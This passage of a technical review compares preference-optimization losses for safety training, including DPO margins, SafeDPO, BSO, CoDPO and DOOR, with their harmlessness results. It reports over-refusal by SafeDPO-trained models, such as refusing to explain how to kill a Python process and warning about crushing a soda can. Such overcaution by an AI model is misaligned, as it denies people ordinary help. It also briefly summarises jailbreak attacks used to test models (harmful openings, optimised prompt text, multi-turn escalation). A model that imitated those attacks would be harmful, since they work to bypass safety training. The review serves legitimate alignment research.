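For a pair that already meets the condition, the formulas suggest that adding an offset δ to the DPO loss makes the chosen response even less likely. The gap must grow by a further δ/β before the weight drops to the same level, which is 20 when δ = 2 and β = 0.1. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 for every 3 that the gap grows, as in the opening example, it falls by a further 6.7, making the response about 800 times less probable than without the offset. This assumes that the proportions stay constant, which they may not over a long run.

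Xu and colleagues point out that an offset delays saturation without ever making the gradient zero, so the gap keeps growing. They propose label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong. For SimPO's loss, the push becomes proportional to

(1 − ε) · σ(−z) − ε · σ(z), where z = βm − γ

With label smoothing, the gradient changes sign at z = log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.94 for ε = 0.05, and beyond that point training narrows the gap again. In principle, this would also limit displacement. But Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 with averaged log-probabilities, so the sign would change only at a difference of about 30 per token, far beyond any realistic separation. At those settings, smoothing probably only weakens the gradient. With SimPO's β of 2 and γ of 1.6, the sign would change at a more plausible 2.3 per token.

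The measured evidence is indirect. In Meng and colleagues' sweep, the chosen responses became less likely as γ grew, which is consistent with the calculation. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs, IPO, which stops at a finite target, lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses far less than DPO did. But IPO differs from DPO in more than its stopping point, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. The size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses cannot be the whole explanation, since Gate-DPO and IPO reached the same gap while the chosen responses became more likely under one method and less likely under the other.

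A target margin could even reduce displacement when a dataset mixes pairs of two refusals, which separate slowly, with pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, which separate quickly. At β = 0.1, a two-refusal pair with a gap of 3 has nine times the weight of a refusal-against-harm pair with a gap of 30, so DPO concentrates on the kind of pair that caused the damage in the SORRY-Bench experiment. A target margin of 2 cuts that ratio to about three, which leaves the refusal-against-harm pairs with more influence. But the margin also keeps pushing the two-refusal pairs apart for longer, so the net effect depends on the data. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Mouiche and Bahi varied a target margin while tracking how often a model refused.

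## Margins set by safety labels and harm scores

MADPO reduces the weight on a refusal pair because its two responses clearly differ in quality. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, instead add an offset when one response is safe and the other unsafe, however easy the pair looks. They also varied the size of this offset and counted unsafe answers.

### From a prohibition to a preference loss

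Kim and colleagues want a policy that earns high scores and stays close to the reference model, but they require it to give every unsafe response a probability of zero. Earlier methods usually relax this requirement to a limit on the average harm. Kim and colleagues instead set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β), and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so unsafe responses have zero probability.

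Nobody can compute this reward directly, but its effect on preferences is simple: any safe response beats any unsafe one with certainty. Annotators have marked which response in each pair is more helpful and whether each response is safe. SafeDPO uses the safety labels to edit the pairs before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
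- If both are unsafe, the pair is discarded.

The swap reverses the direction of the update, which no change to β or a target margin can do. If annotators found a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal, DPO would push the model towards the harmful answer without the swap and towards the refusal with it.

Kim and colleagues then add a safety margin to the loss. They write it as Δ, which already stands for the log-ratio gap here, so δ replaces it:

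L = −log σ(βΔ − (h_l − h_w)δ)

The label h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. After the editing, the chosen response is always safe, so the offset is δ when the rejected response is unsafe and zero when it is safe. SimPO's γ, by contrast, applies to every pair.

### The gradient weight on a mixed pair

The gradient weight on a mixed pair is βσ(δ − βΔ). The table uses β = 0.1 and the refusal example, and assumes that the whole gap comes from lowering the probability of the 300-token harmful answer. Kim and colleagues used δ = 10 in their main experiments.

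| Gap Δ | Typical harmful token | δ = 0 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0500 | 0.0881 | 0.1000 |
| 30 | 33% | 0.0047 | 0.0269 | 0.0999 |
| 60 | 30% | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.0982 |
| 100 | 26% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.0500 |
| 150 | 22% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.0007 |

With δ = 10, the pair keeps nearly its maximum weight up to a gap of 60 and half of it at a gap of 100. This is a large delay, but a typical harmful token still has a probability of 26% at a gap of 100. Because SafeDPO sums log-probabilities as DPO does, small drops per token in a long harmful answer quickly add up to a large gap. Lowering the harmful answer to the refusal's log-probability of −3.0 per token takes a gap of 600, and the pair would need a margin of 60 to still have half its maximum weight at that gap.

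The margin also changes the relative weights of pairs. At a gap of 30, a mixed pair has 21 times the weight of a pair of two safe responses, which gets no offset. Under Adam, this change in relative weights matters more than their absolute size.

A very large margin keeps the factor σ(δ − βΔ) near 1 throughout training. The update is then effectively unweighted, like the one that made a summarisation model repeat the word "when". Kim and colleagues say this is probably why helpfulness degraded at δ = 50, and they recommend values up to 10.

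### The case for the margin

Kim and colleagues add the margin to strengthen the update because they worry that swapping alone may suppress unsafe responses too gradually. They also prove that the margin leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In a mixed pair, the safe response is always preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the optimum gives the unsafe response zero probability whatever the value of δ.

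A language model can't reach the optimum the theorem describes, because its softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The theorem also gives no reason to choose a margin of 10 over 0 or 50, so only experiments can show which works best.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Kim and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model that they had fine-tuned on the same data. A reward model scored helpfulness, and the scores were rescaled so that the starting model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10. A separate cost model and GPT-4 each judged whether responses were harmless.

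The baselines included Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model and a cost model and then uses reinforcement learning, and SACPO, which aligns a model for helpfulness first and safety second.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO, unsafe-preferred pairs removed | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
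| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| SafeDPO, δ = 10 | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% |

The cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses harmless across five models trained with SafeDPO, which had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. SafeDPO's training took about a twenty-fifth as long as Safe RLHF's.

Human judges saw a smaller lead. Five annotators rated answers to 100 test questions and judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF, so GPT-4's figure of 100% looks too high. They rated about 50% of the answers from both methods helpful, compared with 87% for the starting model. Part of that drop is intended, because Kim and colleagues had told the annotators to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked. GPT-4 instead tended to give harmful answers low marks for helpfulness,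 which favours the safest model.

### How much the margin contributes

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The share of harmless responses was high at every setting. They describe the result with a margin of zero as comparable to Safe RLHF's. If that means about 89% as measured by the cost model, the margin raises the share by roughly eight percentage points.

They also added the margin to the three DPO variants, which don't swap pairs. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model rated harmless.

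| Training data | δ = 0 | δ = 2 | δ = 5 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| Unsafe-preferred pairs removed | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |

At δ = 10, the run in the middle row uses the same loss and pairs as SafeDPO but leaves out the swapped pairs. SafeDPO scored 97.2% in this comparison, so including the swapped pairs added 35 points, while the margin added 12.

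With helpfulness labels, some mixed pairs still have the unsafe response as the chosen one. The offset then has the opposite sign and cuts the pair's starting weight from 0.05 to about 0.000005. The margin can therefore keep such a pair from influencing training, but the chosen and rejected responses must be swapped for the model to learn the refusal from it.

In the run with harmlessness labels, adding the margin cut the share of unsafe responses from 23.2% to 6.1% and raised helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. Kim and colleagues call the improvements from the margin alone modest, which seems too cautious for this run. Harmlessness labels should already favour the safe response in a mixed pair, so the margin strengthened updates in the right direction. This is fairly direct evidence that delaying saturation on safety-relevant pairs can make a model safer.

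The gain may have a second cause. This variant keeps pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and these pairs push the model towards an answer that is less harmful but still unsafe. The margin doesn't apply to them, so they lose influence relative to the mixed pairs. SafeDPO discards pairs with two unsafe responses, which could explain why its results depend less on δ.

### The cost in over-refusal

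XSTest is a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. On the unsafe prompts, GPT-5.1 judged all of SafeDPO's responses harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF and no more than 4% for any other method in the comparison. SafeDPO therefore gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF and refused 23 more harmless requests.

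When asked how to kill a Python process (a running program), the model advised against it and suggested contacting an IT professional. It also warned that crushing an empty soda can may be dangerous. Kim and colleagues argue that some refusals are defensible, such as declining to invent a private email address for Princess Leia, but they accept that the method has a drawback. Their conference slides describe the method as strict safety "at the cost of conservativeness".

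Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, but the margin may also contribute. On a harmless prompt, a refusal and a useful answer are both safe, so a pair that trains the model to answer gets no offset and saturates as usual, while pairs that train it to refuse keep their weight for much longer. They report XSTest results for only one margin, so the separate effects of the margin and the swap are unknown.

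### Is the margin a heuristic?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *BSO* that SafeDPO's margin is "a heuristic rather than derived from the optimization objective". This is a fair description, since *SafeDPO* shows that theory permits a margin but not that it requires one.

Nguyen and colleagues then supply a derivation. They subtract a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. If the chosen response is safe and the rejected one unsafe, the optimal policy satisfies

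βΔ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + C

where r measures helpfulness only. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the helpfulness label as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which equals σ(βΔ − C). The negative logarithm of this is SafeDPO's loss with δ = C.

However, the derivation applies to the original helpfulness labels. Suppose 70% of annotators find a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal. The difference in helpfulness is then log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and the optimal margin βΔ is C − 0.85, which is finite. After a swap, every label favours the refusal and the loss has no finite optimum. Nguyen and colleagues also swap pairs, because a very large C makes training unstable and the swap imitates its effect, but they then add a moderate C. They therefore apply the penalty twice, so the loss they train is not quite the one they derived, and in practice their margin is about as heuristic as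 SafeDPO's.

#### A weight that does not fade

Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) is a family of losses with the same theoretical optimum but different gradient weights. SafeDPO's logistic loss is one member. Write z for βΔ − C on a mixed pair and for βΔ on a pair of two safe responses. The version that Nguyen and colleagues recommend replaces the factor σ(−z) with

W = (e^(−(1 + λ)z) + e^(λz)) / 4

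They found λ = 0.2 best, which gives these values:

| z | SafeDPO's factor | BSO's factor |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 1.0 | about 10^15 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 101 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues criticise the logistic loss because its weight "saturates", by which they mean that it cannot exceed 1 on badly ranked pairs, not that it fades on well-separated ones. Their replacement, BSO, also removes the fading. Its weight never drops below about 0.38, and it grows again as a pair becomes better separated. A refusal pair would therefore never stop contributing, but the loss also lacks the protection that fading provides.

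Nguyen and colleagues' best penalty was C = 30, so a mixed pair starts at z = −30. By the formula, it has about 2 × 10^15 times the weight of a pair of two safe responses. They cap the overall size of the gradient, which keeps it from exploding, but any mixed pairs in the batch would still determine the direction of the update almost entirely. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the other pairs keep a stable influence.

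#### BSO against SafeDPO

Nguyen and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the same dataset as SafeDPO. They report that BSO was more helpful and more often harmless than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO on both models, with a clearer gain on the smaller one. They plot the comparison without giving exact figures, and describe BSO's lead over SafeDPO in harmlessness on the Qwen model as slight. DeepSeek-V4, used as a judge, also rated BSO highest on both measures for the Llama model.

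The advantage depends on tuning. On the Qwen model, values of C well below 30 barely improved harmlessness, and values of 40 or more made it worse. At λ = 0.6 and above, helpfulness and harmlessness both collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that strong safety training may cause over-refusal but report no measurement of it, so it is unclear whether BSO avoids SafeDPO's 12.4% over-refusal.

### An offset proportional to the harm

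A binary label gives the same margin to a mildly unsafe answer and a very dangerous one. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, use a numerical cost c instead. The cost can measure harm, but also length or incorrectness. Let Δc be the cost of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Their method, Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), shifts the log-ratio gap in proportion:

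L = −log σ(βΔ + βλΔc)

Here λ sets the strength of the shift and is unrelated to BSO's λ. When the chosen response is less harmful, Δc is negative, and the shift acts like a target margin of βλ|Δc|.

#### Tilting the reference model

The same loss results from ordinary DPO with a different reference model, one in which costly responses are less likely:

π̃_ref(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−λc(x, y))

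Taking logarithms gives log π̃_ref = log π_ref − λc − log Z. The Z terms cancel as they do in DPO, which leaves Δ + λΔc, as in the loss.

SafeDPO's margin can also be read as a tilt of the reference model. If c is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, then δ = βλ, so a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 100. Training proceeds as if the reference model had made every unsafe response e^100 times less likely relative to the safe ones, and the policy did not yet reflect that change. The tilt subtracts βλc from each response's reward, which matches the penalty that Nguyen and colleagues use when c is binary.

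#### Which pairs get a stronger push

Suppose harm costs run from 0 to 1, with β = 0.1 and λ = 20. The gradient weight is βσ(−βΔ − βλΔc).

| Pair | Δc | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal preferred to a very harmful answer | −1 | 0.0881 | 0.0269 |
| Refusal preferred to a mildly harmful answer | −0.3 | 0.0646 | 0.0083 |
| Two equally safe answers | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0047 |
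| Mildly harmful answer preferred to a refusal | 0.3 | 0.0354 | 0.0027 |
| Very harmful answer preferred to a refusal | 1 | 0.0119 | 0.0007 |

The refusal pair gets the largest margin when the harm is greatest. But the weight in the last two rows stays positive, so these pairs still train the model towards the harmful answer, though more slowly. SafeDPO would reverse these pairs. Liu and Yan want to keep what the model can learn from such preferences. That makes sense when the cost measures length or style, but it is a strange aim when the cost measures serious harm.

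CoDPO also multiplies the loss on these conflicting pairs by an outer weight below 1, chosen before training from the costs in the dataset. The shift λ starts small and increases when the measured cost on the training pairs rises. Liu and Yan call a dataset "self-correcting" if the average cost of its chosen responses is no higher than that of its rejected ones. For such a dataset, every outer weight is 1 and λ is zero, so CoDPO becomes plain DPO.

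#### Results

This happened on PKU-SafeRLHF, the only safety dataset in the experiments. In the version used, which has 73,907 pairs, the preferred response had the worse safety score in only 2.5% of cases, so the experiments never tested the harm-based offset on safety data. Plain DPO also made little progress there, lowering the expected cost from 0.4956 to 0.4928, with each response's cost weighted by the policy's relative preference for it. The rule for intervening checks whether training would raise harm, but a developer whose model often gives harmful answers wants to know whether training will lower it enough.

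Liu and Yan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four other datasets and measured how much the cost rose during training. The cost was length in characters for the helpfulness data (HelpSteer2) and the probability of an incorrect answer for the other three.

| Dataset | Plain DPO | Outer weights only | Weights and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +59 | +20 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K | +0.129 | +0.105 | +0.082 |
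| ARC | +0.055 | +0.049 | +0.046 |
| Math-Calc | +0.071 | +0.068 | +0.066 |

The offset helped on all four, but its effect was small except on GSM8K. The baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists a rise for plain DPO of only 20 on HelpSteer2 and 0.059 on GSM8K, with the same probabilities for the preferred responses. Compared with those figures, the full method would hardly improve on plain DPO for HelpSteer2 and would do worse on GSM8K.

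SafeDPO and CoDPO have different aims, and their results on the GSM8K pairs differ widely. In these pairs, the preferred response has the more detailed explanation, but its answer is wrong 71% of the time. SafeDPO reduced the model's expected cost from 0.363 to 0.010, while CoDPO increased it to 0.445. CoDPO learned the stated preferences better, giving the preferred response an average probability of 0.551, compared with 0.284 for SafeDPO. Liu and Yan note that SafeDPO is designed to satisfy a constraint, not to preserve the preferences. A developer would want SafeDPO's result if the cost measured harmful answers instead of wrong ones.

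### What a finite margin cannot express

A margin applies to the ratio between two particular texts, whereas a prohibition limits how often a model gives any harmful answer to any prompt. The exact harmful answer in the refusal example is so improbable that removing it would leave the overall chance of a harmful answer practically unchanged. Training on the pair makes the model safer only if the effect generalizes to the many other ways of writing such an answer, and no value of δ guarantees that. If the refusal also loses probability, some of that probability may go to harmful texts outside the pair.

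The finite size of the number is not the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues prove that a finite penalty C on all unsafe responses keeps their total probability below ε if

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log[(1 − f)/f] + β log[(1 − ε)/ε]

where r_max and r_min bound the helpfulness reward, and f is the smallest share of probability that the reference model gives to safe responses on any prompt. With a reward range of 10, β = 0.1, f = 1% and ε = one in a million, C needs to be only about 11.8. But this bound holds for the exact optimal policy, with the penalty applied to every unsafe response to every prompt. Setting δ to 11.8 in a loss over 27,000 pairs does not give the same assurance.

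Prompts outside the dataset contribute no gradient. SafeDPO's perfect score on the unsafe XSTest prompts shows that refusals can generalize to new requests, but its refusals of harmless prompts show that they can generalize too far. A margin does not specify which requests the model should refuse. Even within the dataset, SafeDPO discards a pair if both responses are unsafe, so the model may learn nothing about a request that it tends to answer harmfully. Increasing δ would not fix this, but a developer could add a written refusal as a third response.

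Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, limit harm instead of setting a margin. Their method subtracts a multiple of the harm cost from the reward and relabels the pairs by the combined score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this requires separate reward and cost models. A limit on harm is closer to what a developer wants because it applies to the model's own outputs. But it restricts only average harm, so a model could stay within the limit and still occasionally give a very dangerous answer.

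## What safety tests show about these losses

SafeDPO's margin made a model safer, but it needs a safety label for every response. DPO, β-DPO and SimPO don't use such labels. The papers that introduced β-DPO and SimPO did not measure how often their models complied with harmful requests. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty". Their three main benchmarks measure the quality of ordinary chat.

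"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" suggests that the method's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, show some potential for safety. On Mistral-Base, SimPO raised the score from 40.4 to 50.7, but DPO raised it to 53.1. These scores are weak evidence about refusals, because a model can avoid misconceptions and still give accurate instructions for something dangerous.

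General preference data can make a model less safe. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured refusals before and after DPO training on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbot answers. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points overall. The drop ranged from 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, to 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Changing β or γ cannot add preference pairs with refusals to a dataset that has few of them.

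### Two objections to DPO for refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals even when the data are right. They treat each response as a single choice with a raw score s, as if the model picked one whole response from a list. The DPO update is then

−∇L = βσ(−βΔ) · [∇s(y_w) − ∇s(y_l)]

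Their first objection is that DPO saturates, meaning it stops raising the refusal's score soon after that score has gained a little more than the harmful answer's. Zhao and colleagues trained with β = 0.5, where the factor σ(−βΔ) falls to 0.047 at a gap of 6. At β = 0.1, the gap must reach 30 for the factor to fall that far. On the refusal pair, a drop of just 0.02 per token in the harmful answer's log-probability would produce a gap of 6.

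The second objection concerns responses outside the pair. Supervised fine-tuning on a refusal follows the gradient

∇log π(y_w | x) = ∇s(y_w) − Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇s(y)

The normalizing sum lowers the score of every response in proportion to its current probability. In DPO, this sum appears once for the chosen response (the refusal) and once, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one (the harmful answer), so it cancels. Nothing in the loss then lowers the score of a third response. If that response shares features with the refusal, or lacks features of the harmful answer, the update may raise its score and take probability from the refusal.

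A target margin addresses only the first objection. The sum still cancels, and a third response that gains from the update gains for longer.

### DOOR and its results

Zhao and colleagues propose Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which trains the refusal and the harmful answer separately:

L = −log π(y_w | x, h_k) − (2/β) · log σ(−βa_l)

Here h_k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and a_l is the change in that answer's log-probability since the start of training. The first term is supervised training on a refusal that follows a harmful opening, which trains the model to stop partway. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and its effect weakens as that probability falls.

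For a pair without an added opening, the update is

−∇L = ∇log π(y_w | x) − 2σ(βa_l) · ∇log π(y_l | x)

At the first step, a_l is zero and the coefficients on the refusal and the harmful answer are both 1, so DOOR starts in the same direction as DPO. They then diverge because DOOR's push against the harmful answer fades as that answer becomes less likely, while its push towards the refusal continues. At β = 0.5, once the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 30, its coefficient is about 0.0000006 and the refusal's is still 1.

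The paper also says DOOR lowers the scores of all other responses from the start, but the paper's derivation omits the factor of 2 that appears in the loss. With that factor included, the effect is zero at the first step and grows as the harmful answer becomes less likely.

A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. To get the weight of each refusal token, it divides the token's probability under a DPO-trained model by its probability under the reference model, then takes the fifth root. A token that DPO made 32 times more likely gets a weight of 2.

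The training data combined refusals, harmful answers and ordinary instructions. Zhao and colleagues then attacked the models in several ways, such as starting the model's reply with harmful text, adding optimised text to the prompt, and working up to a harmful request over several turns. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. HellaSwag is a test of common-sense reasoning.

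| Method | Harmful opening | Added text | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Supervised, with harmful openings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 |

DPO made the model safer against two of the three attacks. It was clearly worse than supervised training only when the reply began with harmful text, and supervised training came within two points of DOOR on that test. Most of the gain on that test seems to come from training the model to refuse after harmful openings, and changing β or γ would not provide that training. On a smaller Gemma 2 model, DPO resisted the multi-turn attack better than supervised training or DOOR did.

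The DPO baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Zhao and colleagues trained every method for ten epochs at a learning rate of 10^(−5), with two examples per batch. Meng and colleagues trained DPO for one epoch and searched learning rates between 3 × 10^(−7) and 10^(−6).

Zhao and colleagues report that DPO also increased over-refusal on XSTest, from 40.9% to 45.6%. However, these rates probably count refusals of the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse, as well as its 250 harmless ones. Every XSTest rate in the paper's table matches a whole number of refusals out of all 450 prompts, and several are impossible with only the 250 harmless ones. A model that refused only the unsafe prompts would score 44.4%, so the increase could reflect more correct refusals, more mistaken ones, or both.

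Zhao and colleagues found that after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. This fits likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found when DPO training on refusals lowered refusal rates. It fits the saturation argument less well, since a gradient that fades too early would still leave the refusal slightly more likely than before. Zhao and colleagues do not separate the two causes, and DOOR changes both the weight and the direction of the update, so its success is not evidence that a larger margin would have helped DPO.

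### Near-perfect training, unchanged answers

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO. The model has 1.72 billion parameters and complied with nearly all harmful requests. The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing dataset and over-optimised the model without improving its safety. The third trained the second generation of the model on about 28,400 pairs from other sources, and Menezes and colleagues say only that it did not change the model's safety.

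The second attempt is the most informative. It had two rounds and used a β of 0.1. Each pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer that the model itself had given.

| Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Training accuracy | Held-out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^(−7) | 24 | about 0 | about 0.006 | 56% | not reported |
| 10^(−6) | 153 | +0.85 | 1.03 | about 100% | 0 of 16 |

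After the second round, the loss ranked nearly every training pair correctly, yet the model refused none of the 16 held-out requests.

#### What a margin of 1.0 means

The abstract calls the margin of 1.0 "perfect", but a reward margin, unlike an accuracy, has no maximum. The report does not define its margin, but the column beside it is named "rewards/chosen", which in common DPO software means β times the change in the chosen response's log-probability. If the report uses the name the same way, the margin is βΔ, averaged over pairs.

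The refusal's log-probability has then risen by 8.5 and the harmful answer's has fallen by 1.8, so the log-ratio gap is 10.3. A pair at the average margin has a gradient weight of σ(−1.03) = 0.26, about half its starting weight. Saturation has barely begun, so it cannot explain the failure on its own. Displacement cannot either, because the refusals have become more likely.

A simpler explanation is that the refusals started out so improbable that this increase was too small to matter. A rise of 8.5 makes a refusal about 4,900 times more probable, but in the report's 20-token example refusal, it is 0.43 per token. That raises the probability of a typical token from 5% to about 8%, so a model that picks likely tokens would still comply.

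Menezes and colleagues similarly argue that training accuracy and margin compare two fixed texts, while the first few tokens the model generates determine whether it refuses. They advise developers never to trust these figures without checking generated answers.

More training might have been enough, since half of the gradient remained. An offset of 2 in the loss would have raised the weight at this gap from 0.026 to 0.073. But with every pair at a similar gap, Adam would cancel most of that increase, and more steps or a higher learning rate could have much the same effect.

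#### The supervised alternative

Supervised training on refusals raised the refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests from between 1% and 3% to 97.2%. The final model also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 acceptable requests. The training set contained 1,539 refusal examples, along with helpful answers and general instructions.

The data mixture strongly affected over-refusal. In a small test, the model wrongly refused 32.4% of acceptable requests when general instructions made up 10% of the data, and 5.9% when they made up 50%. Any comparison of losses would need to hold this mixture fixed.

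The DPO result comes from one small model and only 16 test attempts. Finding no refusals in so few attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. The second DPO attempt also used the first generation of the model, whereas the 97.2% came from the second generation, so the two figures are not a controlled comparison of DPO with supervised training.

### Where in a refusal the gradient falls

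The gradient weight is one number for the whole pair, but the update has a separate term for each token. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask which tokens receive most of the update. They start from a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Once a reply opens with an apology, even a model without safety training can usually carry on refusing.

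This affects the gradient because a token that the model already predicts with confidence contributes little to it. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predicted probabilities to the raw scores has a norm below √(2ε), which is 0.14 at 99% confidence. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the model is this confident at every late position, both supervised training and DPO mainly change its predictions for the first few tokens and leave those for the rest of the reply close to the original model's.

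Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, using two Llama models without safety training. The probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off at around 50%, far from certainty. They argue that 50% is high for open-ended text, where many wordings could come next, and describe the result as supporting a softer version of the assumption.

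At 50%, the theorem is of little use, because its limit is 1 when ε = 0.5. The gradient for a token of probability p is scaled by 1 − p, as under SimPO, and this factor gives a better idea of the balance between opening and later tokens. Suppose a refusal has five opening tokens at 10% each and fifteen later ones at 50%. The factor is 0.9 for each opening token and 0.5 for each later one, so the later tokens contribute 7.5 in total, against 4.5 for the opening.

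Zhao and colleagues found that DPO changed their models mainly at the first few positions of a response. This may be because refusals to very different requests open with the same few words, so updates to those openings reinforce one another, while updates to the later text vary from pair to pair.

The meaning of a saturated pair depends on where in the answer the change falls. The refusal example spreads the drop of 30 in log-probability evenly over the harmful answer. If the whole drop fell on the first five tokens instead, each would lose 6, and its probability would go from 37% to about 0.1%. The gap and the gradient weight would be the same, but the model would almost never open its reply that way. Saturation would then come at a reasonable time for ordinary requests, but the model would still be likely to continue the harmful answer if something else supplied the opening.

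β, γ and pair weights cannot choose between these outcomes, and neither can SimPO's averaging, which treats early and late tokens within a response alike.

### Comparisons on safety benchmarks

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports the clearest gain from changing which tokens the loss includes. Its method, POET, cuts both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one before applying the loss. Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the safer response as the preferred one, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 45.2% of AdvBench prompts safely after ordinary DPO and 82.1% with POET. For a Llama 3 model, the figures were 78.3% and 87.3%.

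The paper attributes the gain to early tokens, where a refusal and a harmful answer usually diverge. Saturation may also contribute. If POET cut the harmful answer in the refusal example to 20 tokens, a fall of 0.1 per token would produce a gap of 2 instead of 30, and σ(−βΔ) would be 0.45 instead of 0.047. The gain is the best available sign that DPO loses useful gradient on long harmful answers, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) makes a related argument for SimPO, whose averaging suits pairs with a short refusal and a long harmful answer.

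Few studies directly compare DPO and SimPO on harmful requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested both in ten languages. On one model and benchmark, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time after DPO and 11.1% after SimPO. Nearly all of the difference comes from a single language, where the rates were 53.3% and 77.1%. In the other nine, the rates averaged about 3.5% and 3.7%. These results are not evidence that SimPO's larger gradient on misranked pairs made the model safer.

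Rankings of other losses differ between studies. KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad one at a time, did better than DPO in the same multilingual test, at 7.0%. It did worse than DPO in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), where the safety scores on prompts unlike the training data were 0.905 for DPO, 0.785 for KTO and 0.731 for ORPO, which needs no reference model.

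Other results show that plain DPO can work well on safety data. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports that DPO cut successful attacks from 59.7% to 3.0% in a system that also screens incoming prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa model trained first on example refusals and then with DPO refused every harmful prompt and only 11% of harmless ones. However, 94% to 95% of its refusals had low linguistic quality. After supervised training alone, up to 45% of responses to harmful prompts had been of medium or high quality. The paper's explanation is that DPO rewards a refusal for being more likely than compliance and gives no incentive to write it fluently.

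| Source | Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Mistral 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers, AdvBench | DPO 45.2%, with POET 82.1% |
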